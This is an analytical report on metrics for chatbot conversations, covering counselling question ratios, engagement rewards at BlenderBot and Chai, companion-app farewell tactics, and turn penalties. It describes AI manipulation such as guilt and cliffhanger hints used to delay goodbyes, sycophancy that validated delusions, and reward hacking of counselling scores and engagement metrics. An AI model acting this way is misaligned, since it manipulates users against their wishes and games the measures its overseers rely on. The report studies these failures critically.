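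A likely reason is the kind of question asked. Huang and colleagues had assistants classify every question in the two experiments. About 41 per cent were follow-up questions, which ask for more about something the partner has said, such as asking someone planning a trip to Canada whether they have been there before. Another 28 per cent switched to a new topic. A higher rate of follow-up questions predicted more liking, but a higher rate of topic switches did not. People told to ask many questions also asked a larger share of follow-ups than people told to ask few, 41.5 per cent against 28.0 per cent. The chatbots probably did not ask more follow-ups in this way. See and colleagues found that conditional training could teach a model to produce a question mark, but largely failed to teach it to relate its reply to the partner's last message.

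The evidence for follow-ups is weaker than the evidence for asking more in general, because the researchers assigned the number of questions at random but not the kind. Attentive people may ask more follow-up questions and be likeable for other reasons. Huang and colleagues also analysed recordings of 110 speed daters, using a program that recognised follow-up questions with 87 per cent accuracy. Daters with a higher follow-up rate received more requests for a second date. An 8 per cent difference in the rate went with about one more success in an evening of 20 dates. But the link was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for how desirable each dater was overall, so the data don't establish that a person does better on the dates where they ask more.

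When 612 outsiders read the conversations from the second experiment, they liked the frequent askers no more than the others, and slightly preferred the people who had received many questions. Human raters and language-model judges that see only a chatbot's transcripts may therefore miss the effect of its questions on the person answering them.

Journals have retracted other papers by Francesca Gino, one of the five authors, but not this one. The other four said on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report where their data came from, that she had not been involved in collecting data for any of the paper's studies. *Correction to "It doesn't hurt to ask"* (2025) reports that an independent audit found several minor reporting errors, none of which changed the substantive result of any hypothesis test, and no reason to doubt the data collection.

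The speed-dating analysis is disputed. Kluger and Malloy (2019) reanalysed the data in *Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior* and came to different conclusions. Yeomans, Brooks and colleagues replied in *It helps to ask* (2019) that the critics had tested the wrong variables and made analytical choices that did not suit the data. This dispute does not affect the two randomised experiments.

### Two reflections for every question

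Counselling has its own standards for questions, and one of the best known treats a high rate as a fault. Motivational interviewing is a method that helps people change a behaviour, such as drinking, by drawing out their own reasons for changing. Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, describe a system, the MITI, for judging how well a clinician uses it. A coder normally listens to a random 20 minutes of a session, rates four qualities from 1 to 5, and counts particular behaviours. These include questions and reflections, which are statements that give back what the client has said or seems to mean. "You are worried about your drinking; has this been a problem before?" contains one of each. The ratio is then

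reflection-to-question ratio = number of reflections ÷ number of questions

Lyssn, a company whose software scores counselling sessions, sets a benchmark of one reflection per question (1:1) for fair practice and two per question (2:1) for good practice. It also expects 40 per cent of reflections (fair) or 50 per cent (good) to be complex, meaning they add substantial meaning or emphasis to the client's words. Another score averages two of the coder's ratings, one for encouraging the client's arguments for change and one for not dwelling on those against it, with benchmarks of 3.5 (fair) and 4.0 (good).

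The manual's empathy scale distinguishes between kinds of question. Its examples of the lowest rating include asking nothing but "information-seeking questions", while its description of high empathy includes insightful questions that build on what the clinician has heard. This fits the results on follow-up questions. But the ratio counts both kinds alike, so it limits good questions along with bad ones. If a turn earns at most one reflection, a clinician can reach two reflections per question only by asking questions in at most half of the turns.

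A chatbot trained on the ratio could raise it in several unhelpful ways. Under the manual, each behaviour is counted only once per turn, so three questions in one message count as one. The chatbot could also repeat the client's words after every message. Lyssn's benchmark for complex reflections discourages parroting, but it could encourage confident guesses about what the client means, and reflections that often misinterpret the client receive a low empathy rating under the manual. The chatbot could also reflect the client's arguments against changing, which would improve the ratio but work against the purpose of the session. The coder penalises this in the ratings of the whole session, even when the technique is otherwise correct. These ratings make the system harder to exploit, but they require the human judgement that counting was supposed to avoid.

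Reaching 2:1 isn't by itself evidence that clients get better. The MITI measures whether a clinician is practising motivational interviewing, not whether the client later drinks less. It also doesn't record the client's side of the process. *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, the manual published by CASAA, the addiction research centre at the University of New Mexico, explains that the system is too short to include the client's own talk in favour of change, which longer coding systems capture. The benchmarks are reasonable for checking whether a trainee has learned the method, but a developer who wants to use them as optimisation targets would first have to show that the ratio predicts client outcomes.

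### More questions as a sign of progress

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DiaCBT*, applied nearly the opposite standard to questions in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which a therapist helps clients examine the thoughts behind their distress. They used a language model to write 540 counselling sessions for 108 fictional clients, with excerpts from existing CBT transcripts as examples, and had people screen and edit the results. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with about 7 billion weights, to imitate the therapist. The training did not reward questions, but the researchers took the increase in questions and turns in later conversations with 140 simulated clients as a sign of better questioning.

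The table compares the trained model with the same model before training and with two other counselling models, PsyChat and CAMEL. The paper uses "turn" for what this report calls an exchange. The fourth column shows the average number of questions divided by the average number of exchanges. A language model judged success.

| Model | Exchanges | Questions | Questions per exchange | Success rate |
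|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 6.72 | 4.46 | 0.66 | 44% |
| PsyChat | 8.92 | 7.18 | 0.80 | 73% |
| CAMEL | 9.42 | 7.66 | 0.81 | 67% |
| Qwen after training | 12.05 | 9.04 | 0.75 | 77% |

The number of questions doubled, mostly because conversations became longer. Exchanges rose by 79 per cent and questions per exchange by 13 per cent. The trained model asked fewer questions per exchange than either PsyChat or CAMEL.

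Oddly, Zhou and colleagues describe the average number of turns as a measure of efficiency in reaching the goal, yet they mark a higher number as better. Longer conversations may be right for therapy, where an untrained model tends to give general advice and finish early, but they are not more efficient. The extra turns may also have raised the success rate, since a grader that checks for success during the conversation has more chances to find it.

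Other scores were mixed. After training, a language-model judge's ratings on a 0-to-6 scale rose from 4.04 to 5.03 for guided discovery, the skill of helping clients reach their own conclusions, but fell from 5.70 to 5.35 for interpersonal effectiveness. The simulated clients' positive emotions improved more than before training, and their negative emotions improved slightly less.

Three human annotators partly agreed with the overall ranking when they compared the trained model's conversations with those of its rivals. They preferred it to CAMEL by 88 to 34 and to PsyChat by 106 to 24, with the rest ties, although they found both rivals' replies relevant more often than the trained model's. The paper does not describe these annotators as therapists. They also never judged the untrained model, so their votes cannot confirm that the rise from 4.46 to 9.04 questions was an improvement. Both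 rivals asked more questions per exchange, so the annotators can't simply have been rewarding a high question rate.

Zhou and colleagues tried to measure quality by counting in-depth questions, which invite clients to describe their thoughts, feelings or experiences in detail. They classed 87 per cent of CAMEL's questions as in-depth, against 82 per cent for the trained model. Yet from their own reading of the transcripts, they criticise CAMEL for asking mostly closed questions, which a client can answer with yes or no.

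The published excerpts show that a question count can miss whether the questions are generic or repetitive. In PsyChat's excerpt, six of the seven therapist messages end with "Is that right?" or "What do you think?", which raise the total without asking about anything in particular. In the trained model's excerpt, four messages in a row ask whether the client has "ever thought about" something.

### One session under both standards

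A sample session from the DiaCBT training data is short enough to score by hand. The client is a marketing manager who fears failing in front of the team. The therapist asks a question in eleven of the twelve exchanges, usually after a sentence of acknowledgement. In one message, the therapist observes that the pressure to avoid failure seems to weigh on the client and then asks how the client usually responds, which counts as one reflection and one question. Later the client suggests keeping a journal, and the therapist praises the idea and asks what insights it might bring, which counts as a question but not a reflection.

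On a fairly strict reading, six of the therapist's messages contain a reflection. A lenient coder might accept two more, which are closer to general remarks about anxiety. The table's right-hand column shows a hypothetical rewrite of the same length, designed to reach 2:1.

| | As written | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 12 | 12 |
| Messages with a question | 11 | 5 |
| Messages with a reflection | 6 | 10 |
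| Reflection-to-question ratio | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| By Lyssn's benchmarks | below fair | good |
| By Zhou and colleagues' count | above the trained model's average | close to the untrained model's average |

Even the lenient coding gives 8 ÷ 11 = 0.73, which is below the benchmark for fair practice. To reach 2:1, the therapist would have to replace most of the questions with statements. Instead of asking what drives the client to withdraw from colleagues, the therapist might say, "You keep your distance so that nobody can find you wanting." The client could accept this, correct it or go on talking. But the therapist would have supplied an interpretation that, in CBT, the client is supposed to work out with the help of questions.

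The MITI may be the wrong instrument for this session. It requires the coder to know the goal for change in advance, and the manual warns that sessions without one may be unsuitable. Here the client settles on a goal (to see failure as a chance to learn) only in the second-to-last exchange. CBT and motivational interviewing also overlap in practice. Increasing the client's motivation, one of the 14 strategies in DiaCBT, accounts for 171 of the 2,613 labelled segments. Reflections might be more useful in those segments and questions more useful when the therapist is examining a particular thought, so a single target for the whole session could be wrong for both kinds of segment.

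### Choosing questions without a target rate

An alternative is to drop the target rate and decide at each turn whether a question would help. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, built a system called PUMA that works this way. It keeps an estimate of the client's hidden state, such as how ready they are to act, and predicts how each possible action would change it. It then picks the action a with the lowest score:

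G(a) = expected uncertainty about the client's next state + expected distance of the client's reply from a preferred reply

The second term is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the system's model of preferred outcomes assigns to the client's predicted reply. A question scores well if the answer is likely to remove a lot of uncertainty. As the estimate of the client's state becomes more certain, another question would remove less uncertainty, which favours doing something else. The question rate results from these choices and can differ between clients.

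Luo and colleagues tested PUMA on counselling and motivational-interviewing benchmarks and report better long-term outcomes than with strong language-model baselines. The benchmarks include labels for the client's hidden state, which real clients do not provide. The second term of the formula also brings back the risk of reward hacking. If the preferred reply is a statement of willingness to change, the system can improve its score by leading clients to say they are willing, whether or not they mean it.

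## Chatbots optimised to keep people talking

A social chatbot has no set task, such as booking a ticket or preparing someone for an exam, so its developers have few obvious ways to tell whether a conversation went well. Because bored users can leave at any time, developers may be tempted to treat staying as a sign of satisfaction. Jaques and colleagues dropped conversation length from their rewards after comparing it with users' votes. In 2023, two other groups optimised for versions of conversation length, using records from far more conversations than Jaques and colleagues had.

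### Predicting whether the user will reply

Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot online for the public and later released the conversations with identifying details removed. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million of the chatbot's messages from August 2022 to January 2023, and the users' replies. They labelled each message good or bad according to what the user did next, rather than paying people to rate this training data. In one version, a message was good if the user replied at all. In others, the reply had to be at least 20 words long, or to have at least five words and be classified as joyful by software.

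For each kind of label, the researchers trained a classifier to predict from the conversation so far whether a new message would turn out good. They then reranked 20 candidate replies from BlenderBot by their predicted probability of being good.

The researchers also tried to predict how many turns were still to come. They labelled a message good if at least 2, 3, 5 or 10 further user messages followed it. The best of these classifiers was right 58.7 per cent of the time on a test set where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy stayed below 60 per cent even when they left out short conversations, and the total number of words the user would still write was about as hard to predict. This isn't surprising, since people also stop chatting for reasons unrelated to the conversation. Pang and colleagues dropped both labels because they considered the accuracy too low. Whether the user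 replied at all was easier to predict, at 67.8 per cent, which made it the closest available substitute for conversation length.

Crowd workers compared the reranked replies with those of the ordinary BlenderBot, and a language model checked 200 replies from each version for controversial, unfriendly and information-seeking content. The remaining comparisons in each row of the table were ties.

| Label used for reranking | Average classifier score, before and after | Preferred ordinary / reranked | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeking information |
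|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| User replied | 0.957, 0.999 | 33.0% / 32.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Reply of at least 20 words | 0.332, 0.708 | 31.0% / 43.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Joyful reply of at least 5 words | 0.486, 0.766 | 27.0% / 36.5% | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

The classifier scores had to rise because the system always picked the highest-scoring candidate. When the label was whether the user replied, the ordinary chatbot already scored 0.957. Reranking raised the score almost to its maximum, but people liked the new replies no better. The replies also became more controversial and more often unfriendly. Pang and colleagues suspect that such messages provoke users into answering once more.

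The evidence for this side effect is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Controversial messages rose from 34 to 49 out of 200, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance if the two sets are treated as independent samples. The rise in unfriendly messages, from 18 to 25, could easily be chance. The difference between the labels is much clearer, since reranking for joyful replies produced 17 controversial messages, about a third as many as reranking for any reply.

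Both labels that required more than a reply significantly increased people's preference for the chatbot, but they had different side effects. Training on the 20-word label led to as many unfriendly messages as training on the reply label. A user may write at length because the chatbot has said something interesting or infuriating, and Pang and colleagues point out that a long reply could be a tirade. The joy label excludes most tirades, but using it raised the share of replies that sought off-topic information from 3 to 8 per cent.

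Optimising for any label in the table made the chatbot seek information more often, although none of the labels rewarded questions. Asking a question is an easy way to get a reply, so a developer who optimises for continued conversation may unintentionally raise the question ratio. The researchers suggest that some questions were slightly irrelevant and served mainly to keep the user engaged.

The preference results also need some caution. The researchers collected 100 comparisons for each label, then another 100 only where the first results looked promising, which favours labels that did well by luck. They also tested a simpler method that ranked candidates by the probability BlenderBot assigned them. Against this method, the joy label led by only 33.0 to 29.0 per cent, which was not significant. The researchers did not put the reranked versions online, so it is unknown whether users would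 have replied to them more often.

### Mean conversation length at Chai

Chai is an app for chatting with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. Its developers could test their rewards on live users, as Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. The company, Chai Research, aimed for retention, its "north star metric", which it defines as the percentage of new users who send at least one message on day 30.

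Retention is expensive to measure. The company has to keep a group of users on the same model for a month, and a bad model may drive them away. The developers therefore compared models by mean conversation length:

mean conversation length = total user messages in all sessions ÷ number of sessions

Each user message comes with a chatbot response, so the metric counts exchanges. It needed about twelve hours of data instead of thirty days.

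The app also produced training labels at almost no cost. With 70 million responses a day and about 11 in each conversation, Chai recorded some 6 million endings daily, plus 14 million retries, where a user pressed a button for a different response. Irvine and colleagues labelled a response as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. With K = 1, this is the same as the reply label in the BlenderBot study. K = 2 worked better, but larger values did not help further, which fits Pang and colleagues' difficulty predicting far ahead.

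The developers trained a small reward model on these labels and used it to pick the best of four candidate responses. The candidates usually came from a chatbot with 6 billion weights that the developers had trained further on novels. In A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions of a product, a reward model trained on 12 million examples lengthened conversations by 51 per cent. With more candidates to choose from, the increase was up to 70 per cent.

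A weak prediction can apparently still have a large effect when the system applies it to every message. But conversation length also depended on things other than what the chatbot wrote. When the developers delayed each response by one second, conversations were 3 per cent shorter, and when they delayed it by two seconds, 6 per cent shorter.

The developers tested retention by giving separate groups of at least 10,000 new users a chatbot with one of three reward models or with none. The changes below are relative to the chatbot without a reward model, so a 30 per cent increase would raise a retention rate of 10 per cent to 13 per cent.

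| What the reward model predicted | Mean conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% ± 4.4 |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% ± 4.5 |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% ± 4.5 |

The paper's summary links the 70 per cent gain in conversation length to a gain of more than 30 per cent in retention, but these figures come from different experiments. The version with the best retention lengthened conversations by 16.8 per cent. Of the three versions, the one that lengthened conversations most had the smallest gain in retention, about half that of the version trained only to avoid retries.

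The company normally tested a model for retention only if it beat the previous best on conversation length. A model trained on retries would not have passed that filter, and the developers discovered its value because they deliberately tested it alongside the others.

Mean conversation length predicts retention to some extent, since all three reward models improved both, but it is much less useful for choosing between the models. This may be because users retry when a specific response disappoints them, whereas they can end a conversation for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

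These tests did not address whether either number is a valid measure of the user's good. Nobody asked the users whether they were less lonely, or whether they were glad a month later to have spent their evenings with a chatbot. Irvine and colleagues would probably reply that this is too much to expect of an entertainment product. They argue that a social chatbot's purpose is to be engaging and entertaining, and by that standard retention is close to the intended goal.

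Even on the app, the messages users rated highest were not the ones that kept them talking. A reward model that predicted which responses would receive the top rating of four stars changed conversation length by only 1.2 per cent, well within the margin of error. One that predicted which would receive at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7 per cent. Avoiding bad messages seems to have lengthened conversations more than producing excellent ones did, but 84 per cent of ratings were four stars, so the ratings gave little information about how excellent a message was.

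### Delaying the goodbye

Rewarding a chatbot for longer conversations conflicts most directly with the user's wishes when the user is trying to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how companion apps respond to a farewell. They had the language model GPT-4o play a user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps and checked the responses for tactics such as guilt, hints of something still to come, and ignoring the farewell.

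PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59.0 per cent of its responses to farewells, Talkie in 57.0, Replika in 31.0, Character.ai in 26.5 and Chai in 13.5. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, never used any. The paper's overall figure of 37.4 per cent excludes Flourish. With Flourish included, the rate across all 1,200 farewells is 31.2 per cent.

The audit does not establish that anybody trained these apps to delay goodbyes. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, and a clingy reply may be part of the role. Chai, whose developers had published a reward for conversation length, had the lowest rate of the five apps that used such tactics. These companies have an incentive to prolong conversations because they earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, but the audit can't separate the effect of that incentive from imitation of dramatic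 dialogue in the training data.

The experiments give better evidence of the tactics' effects. In one, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion running on GPT-4. The researchers then told them to choose one of three ready-made farewells, and the companion answered with one of six replies, assigned at random. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Companion's reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further time |
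|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| A plea that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| A role-played grab of the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

Judged by turn count, the hint would be by far the best reply. Participants who received it stayed partly out of curiosity, and anger helped to explain the additional messages after every manipulative reply. Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. De Freitas and colleagues repeated the comparison between the hint and a neutral goodbye with 1,160 people. After a 15-minute chat, the hint raised curiosity from 52.5 to 67.7 on a 100-point scale, while expected enjoyment of continuing was 56.8 with the hint and 57.7 without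 it. The hint worked about equally well after a five-minute chat.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. In 75.4 per cent of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Some people were polite, and others asked whether the chatbot was threatening them. Many of the extra turns were further attempts to end the conversation, but a reward for length would count them in the chatbot's favour.

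The setting was somewhat artificial because the participants had not decided when to leave, and the delays were short. Still, the participants had sent a clear goodbye, and the random assignment makes it hard to attribute the difference to the kind of person who stays.

A further experiment suggests that monitoring retention would only partly correct the problem. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a farewell on an imaginary app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the average was 45.6 after a neutral goodbye and 43.0 after the hint, but 73.8 after the grab of the arm and 70.0 after the plea. These are stated intentions about an app that nobody had used. If they are a fair guide to behaviour, a company monitoring retention would drop the grab and the plea but keep the hint, which prolongs conversations most.

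### Four weeks of chatbot use

Any harm from long use should appear over weeks rather than in a single conversation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different topics, and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and individual averages ranged from 1 to nearly 28 minutes.

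After adjusting for scores at the start, people who spent more time per day with the chatbot were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less with other people, and showed more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more compulsive use. The researchers counted minutes instead of messages because voice and text conversations move at different rates, which also makes it difficult to use one turn count for both.

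The study was a randomised trial, but it did not randomise how long participants used the chatbot. People who were having a bad month may have used it more, which would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot did no harm. The pre-registered questions in the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), compare kinds of voice and kinds of conversation, so the trial's design gives no special support to the result about time. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT or the season caused the slight fall in average loneliness over the four weeks.

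Some of the results count against treating time as a measure of harm. People using an expressive voice talked for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for people using text. Yet the voice users showed less emotional dependence than the text users once the analysis adjusted for time. That adjusted result is hard to interpret, because the voice affected how long people talked. But a developer who minimised usage time would have rejected the expressive voice without good evidence that it was worse for users.

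Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomised how relationship-seeking a chatbot was. They built five versions of the model Llama-3.1-70B by adding or subtracting a steering vector, a pattern in the model's internal activations that makes a trait stronger or weaker. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions and showed personal interest in the user, while the least was formal and distant. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

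In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had come to like the warm versions less and the cold ones more. They never found the warm versions more helpful. A company that compared the two in a single session would therefore overestimate how much people would enjoy the warm one later.

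People became more attached to the warm versions than to the cold ones. They felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and the gap widened over the month. At the end of the month, they also expressed more interest in future AI companionship, by 5.8 points. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. The warmest version was less appealing than the moderately warm one, so a company looking for the most engaging personality would probably choose moderate warmth, which also produced the most attachment.

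Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of liking and wanting, a pattern familiar from research on addiction. They classified 23.0 per cent of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning their sadness at parting rose while their enjoyment fell. That figure is hard to interpret because random fluctuation in a few weeks of ratings would put some people in the category anyway. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more fell into the category. Sadness at the end of a conversation is also only a rough measure of wanting to continue it.

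The warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. This was because the political group improved compared with people who had just one conversation, not because the personal group got worse. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have taken time away from something better. This explanation is tentative because they did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation and four-week trials.

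These results are a reason for caution about optimising for engagement, but they do not show that long conversations harm people in general. Because the trial prescribed daily sessions, it could not test whether users of the warm versions would have chosen to come back more often.

### What OpenAI says it optimises

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that "aimed to please the user", according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI blamed excessive training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which measure short-term approval. Some testers had felt that something was off, but the company went ahead because the A/B test results were good.

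The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes its finding that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to a model too eager to prolong conversations. Managers overruled the team when tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises the same investigation and reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. If this account is right, return rates failed much as conversation length would be expected to, because a flattering model can improve both.

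In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Developers who penalise task assistants for every extra turn similarly assume that shorter conversations are better.

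But in the same post, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. This is close to Chai's retention measure. It works better than time spent for somebody who gets a quick answer and comes back next week with another problem, but it can't distinguish that person from somebody who returns every night because the chatbot agrees with their delusions. Measuring whether users did what they came for would be closer to the intended goal, but the post gives no method for doing so.

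OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) repeated that the company does not optimise for time spent and announced tests of advertisements below some answers. Advertising gives the company a new reason to want more messages, since each answer is a possible place for an advertisement. Communicate reports that Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned about these commercial incentives. OpenAI also still treats audience size as good news, announcing record numbers of daily and weekly users in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. None of this contradicts the promise about time, because more people can use a product while each spends less time on it. But outsiders cannot tell from such statements which metrics OpenAI uses to decide whether to release a new model.

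In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the complaints allege that the company tried to increase engagement and build dependency, and cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence. The trials of chatbot use could not measure the company's intentions, but courts may now examine them.

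### Whether continued use reveals a preference

The best defence of engagement as a target is revealed preference, an approach economists often use to infer what people want from what they choose. On this view, a person who keeps returning to a companion app for a month, despite having many other things to do, gives better evidence of its value than any crowd worker who reads the transcript, because the user knows how the conversation fits into the rest of their life. Developers who ignore that choice put their own view of how the user should spend an evening ahead of the user's.

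This argument has some force, particularly for entertainment. We don't expect a detective novel to make its readers less lonely, and it would be odd to demand more of a role-playing chatbot. The trial by Kirk and colleagues also gives the argument some support. The largest group of participants, 45.2 per cent, came to like the chatbot more and to feel sadder at parting from it, as one would expect of an ordinary attachment to something enjoyable.

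The argument assumes, however, that the choice reflects what the user wants and not a momentary impulse the chatbot has triggered. The goodbye experiments are the clearest counterexample to this assumption. Participants typed more messages while saying they wanted to go, and the most effective reply left their enjoyment unchanged. Their extra messages may show only that they were curious about what the chatbot had hinted at.

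Return visits are better evidence, because the user has had time to think between sessions. But a product can also change what people want. In the four-week trial, people randomly assigned to a warm version ended the month wanting more AI companionship than the others did. Using the product therefore created part of their demand, which makes that demand weak evidence that the product was good for them. Defenders can fairly answer that people acquire tastes for opera as well as for cigarettes. Telling these cases apart requires evidence other than demand, such as whether enjoyment lasts or whether the person's life improves. In the trial, the enjoyment faded and the health measures did not change.

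How strongly continued use indicates value depends on what led to it. An unprompted return after a month should count for more than ten extra turns tonight, and turns after a goodbye should count for almost nothing. A developer could stop counting turns at the first farewell, which De Freitas and colleagues detected with a list of only 60 expressions. This would remove the reward for the worst tactics, but only when users say they are leaving. In the three collections they searched, between 77 and 89 per cent of conversations contained no farewell.

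## Assistants penalised for long conversations

People who ask an automated service for a train time usually want a short conversation. Developers of such services therefore lower the system's score for each extra turn, whereas makers of companion apps raise it.

### Fitting the cost of a turn to users' ratings

How much a turn should cost is not obvious. In the 1990s, evaluators could see that one train timetable system succeeded more often than another but needed conversations about twice as long, and they could not tell which difference mattered more to users. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed to derive the answer from users' own satisfaction ratings:

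performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) measures how far the facts exchanged in the conversation, such as the departure city, agree with those in the user's assigned task, beyond the agreement expected by chance. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number of repairs (utterances spent correcting a misunderstanding). N converts every measure into standard deviations from its mean, which makes the weights comparable. To find the weights α and wᵢ, researchers have people complete set tasks and rate their satisfaction, then use linear regression to predict the ratings from κ and the costs.

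Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for sixteen users of two train systems. System A, which confirmed each detail separately, had a kappa of 0.83, an average of 49.5 utterances and a satisfaction score of 2.0. System B confirmed details while asking for the next one. It had a lower kappa, 0.66, but only 27.8 utterances and a satisfaction score of 3.5. The fitted equation was

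performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs)

The number of utterances dropped out of the regression, partly because its correlation with repairs was 0.91. A regression has trouble separating the effects of two counts that rise and fall together, so users in the example may still have cared about length.

The weights are also weak evidence of what would happen if a developer deliberately shortened conversations. If misunderstandings cause both the extra turns and the annoyance, length will predict dissatisfaction, but removing a useful question will shorten the conversation without making users more satisfied. Jaques and colleagues had the same problem with cheerfulness, which correlated with upvotes until they trained a chatbot to be more cheerful.

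With the weights, a developer can predict satisfaction with a system without surveying every user, and can compare two versions of it. Walker and colleagues warned against applying the weights to other systems or tasks without further tests. They also pointed out that their success measure gives no extra credit for a better solution, such as an express train instead of a local one, even though finding it may take longer.

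Later tests support the warning. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes applying the method to three real systems, for email, voice dialling and train timetables. Weights fitted on one system predicted satisfaction on the others with widely varying accuracy, and the method could not distinguish between groups of users. In *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) trained neural regression models to predict human ratings of whole conversations. The predictions correlated well with some of the ratings during development but less well on the final test set, although the different rating scales used there may explain part of the drop.

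### When a question is worth its cost

In reinforcement learning, designers of task-oriented systems usually set the weights by hand:

reward = B × success − c × number of exchanges

The system receives a bonus of B points if it solves the task and loses c points for each exchange. With a bonus of 20 and a penalty of 1, a system that succeeds with probability p after n exchanges scores 20p − n on average. Two clarifying exchanges lose 2 points, so they raise the average score only if they increase the chance of success by more than 2 ÷ 20, or 10 percentage points. In general, k extra exchanges raise the average score if they increase p by more than k × c ÷ B. A penalty of 1 can therefore be severe or trivial, depending on the size of the bonus.

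Suppose a user asks a booking assistant for a restaurant near the station. If the assistant picks one immediately, it satisfies the user 60 per cent of the time. If it first asks about price and cuisine, one question at a time, that rises to 85 per cent. Another user has a harder request, for which eight more exchanges would give a 30 per cent chance of success. Giving up on it earns 0 from that point on. The table shows the average reward for each choice.

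| Cost per exchange | Rise needed for two questions | Guess at once | Ask two questions first | Continue with hard request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 points | 11.5 | 15.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 points | 11 | 14 | −2 |
| 2 | 20 points | 10 | 11 | −10 |
| 3 | 30 points | 9 | 8 | −18 |

The assistant does better by guessing on the ordinary request when the penalty is above 2.5, but it gives up on the hard request at any penalty above 0.75. A penalty that looks reasonable for the ordinary request can therefore make the assistant abandon people with difficult ones. A bonus for finishing early has a similar effect. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), for example, gives a tutor a bonus of 0.1 for ending a dialogue before the limit.

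The formula also scores a wrong booking no worse than no booking. If the designer deducts 20 points for a failure, success is worth 40 points more than failure, and two questions are worth asking once they raise the chance of success by 5 percentage points. But the designer then has to penalise giving up as well, or the assistant can avoid the deduction by quitting.

Questions can also be worth more together than separately. The date of a journey may be useless until the assistant also knows the destination, so a training method that scores each question by its immediate effect may never teach it to ask for the date. Zhang and colleagues, whose reward for questions includes a penalty for each turn, tested this by removing the part of their method that estimates how the conversation will end. The trained model still recovered almost as many facts per question, but the match between its final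 answers and what users wanted fell from 0.64 to 0.58 on requests with an unclear aim, and from 0.67 to 0.60 on the vaguest ones (the maximum is 1).

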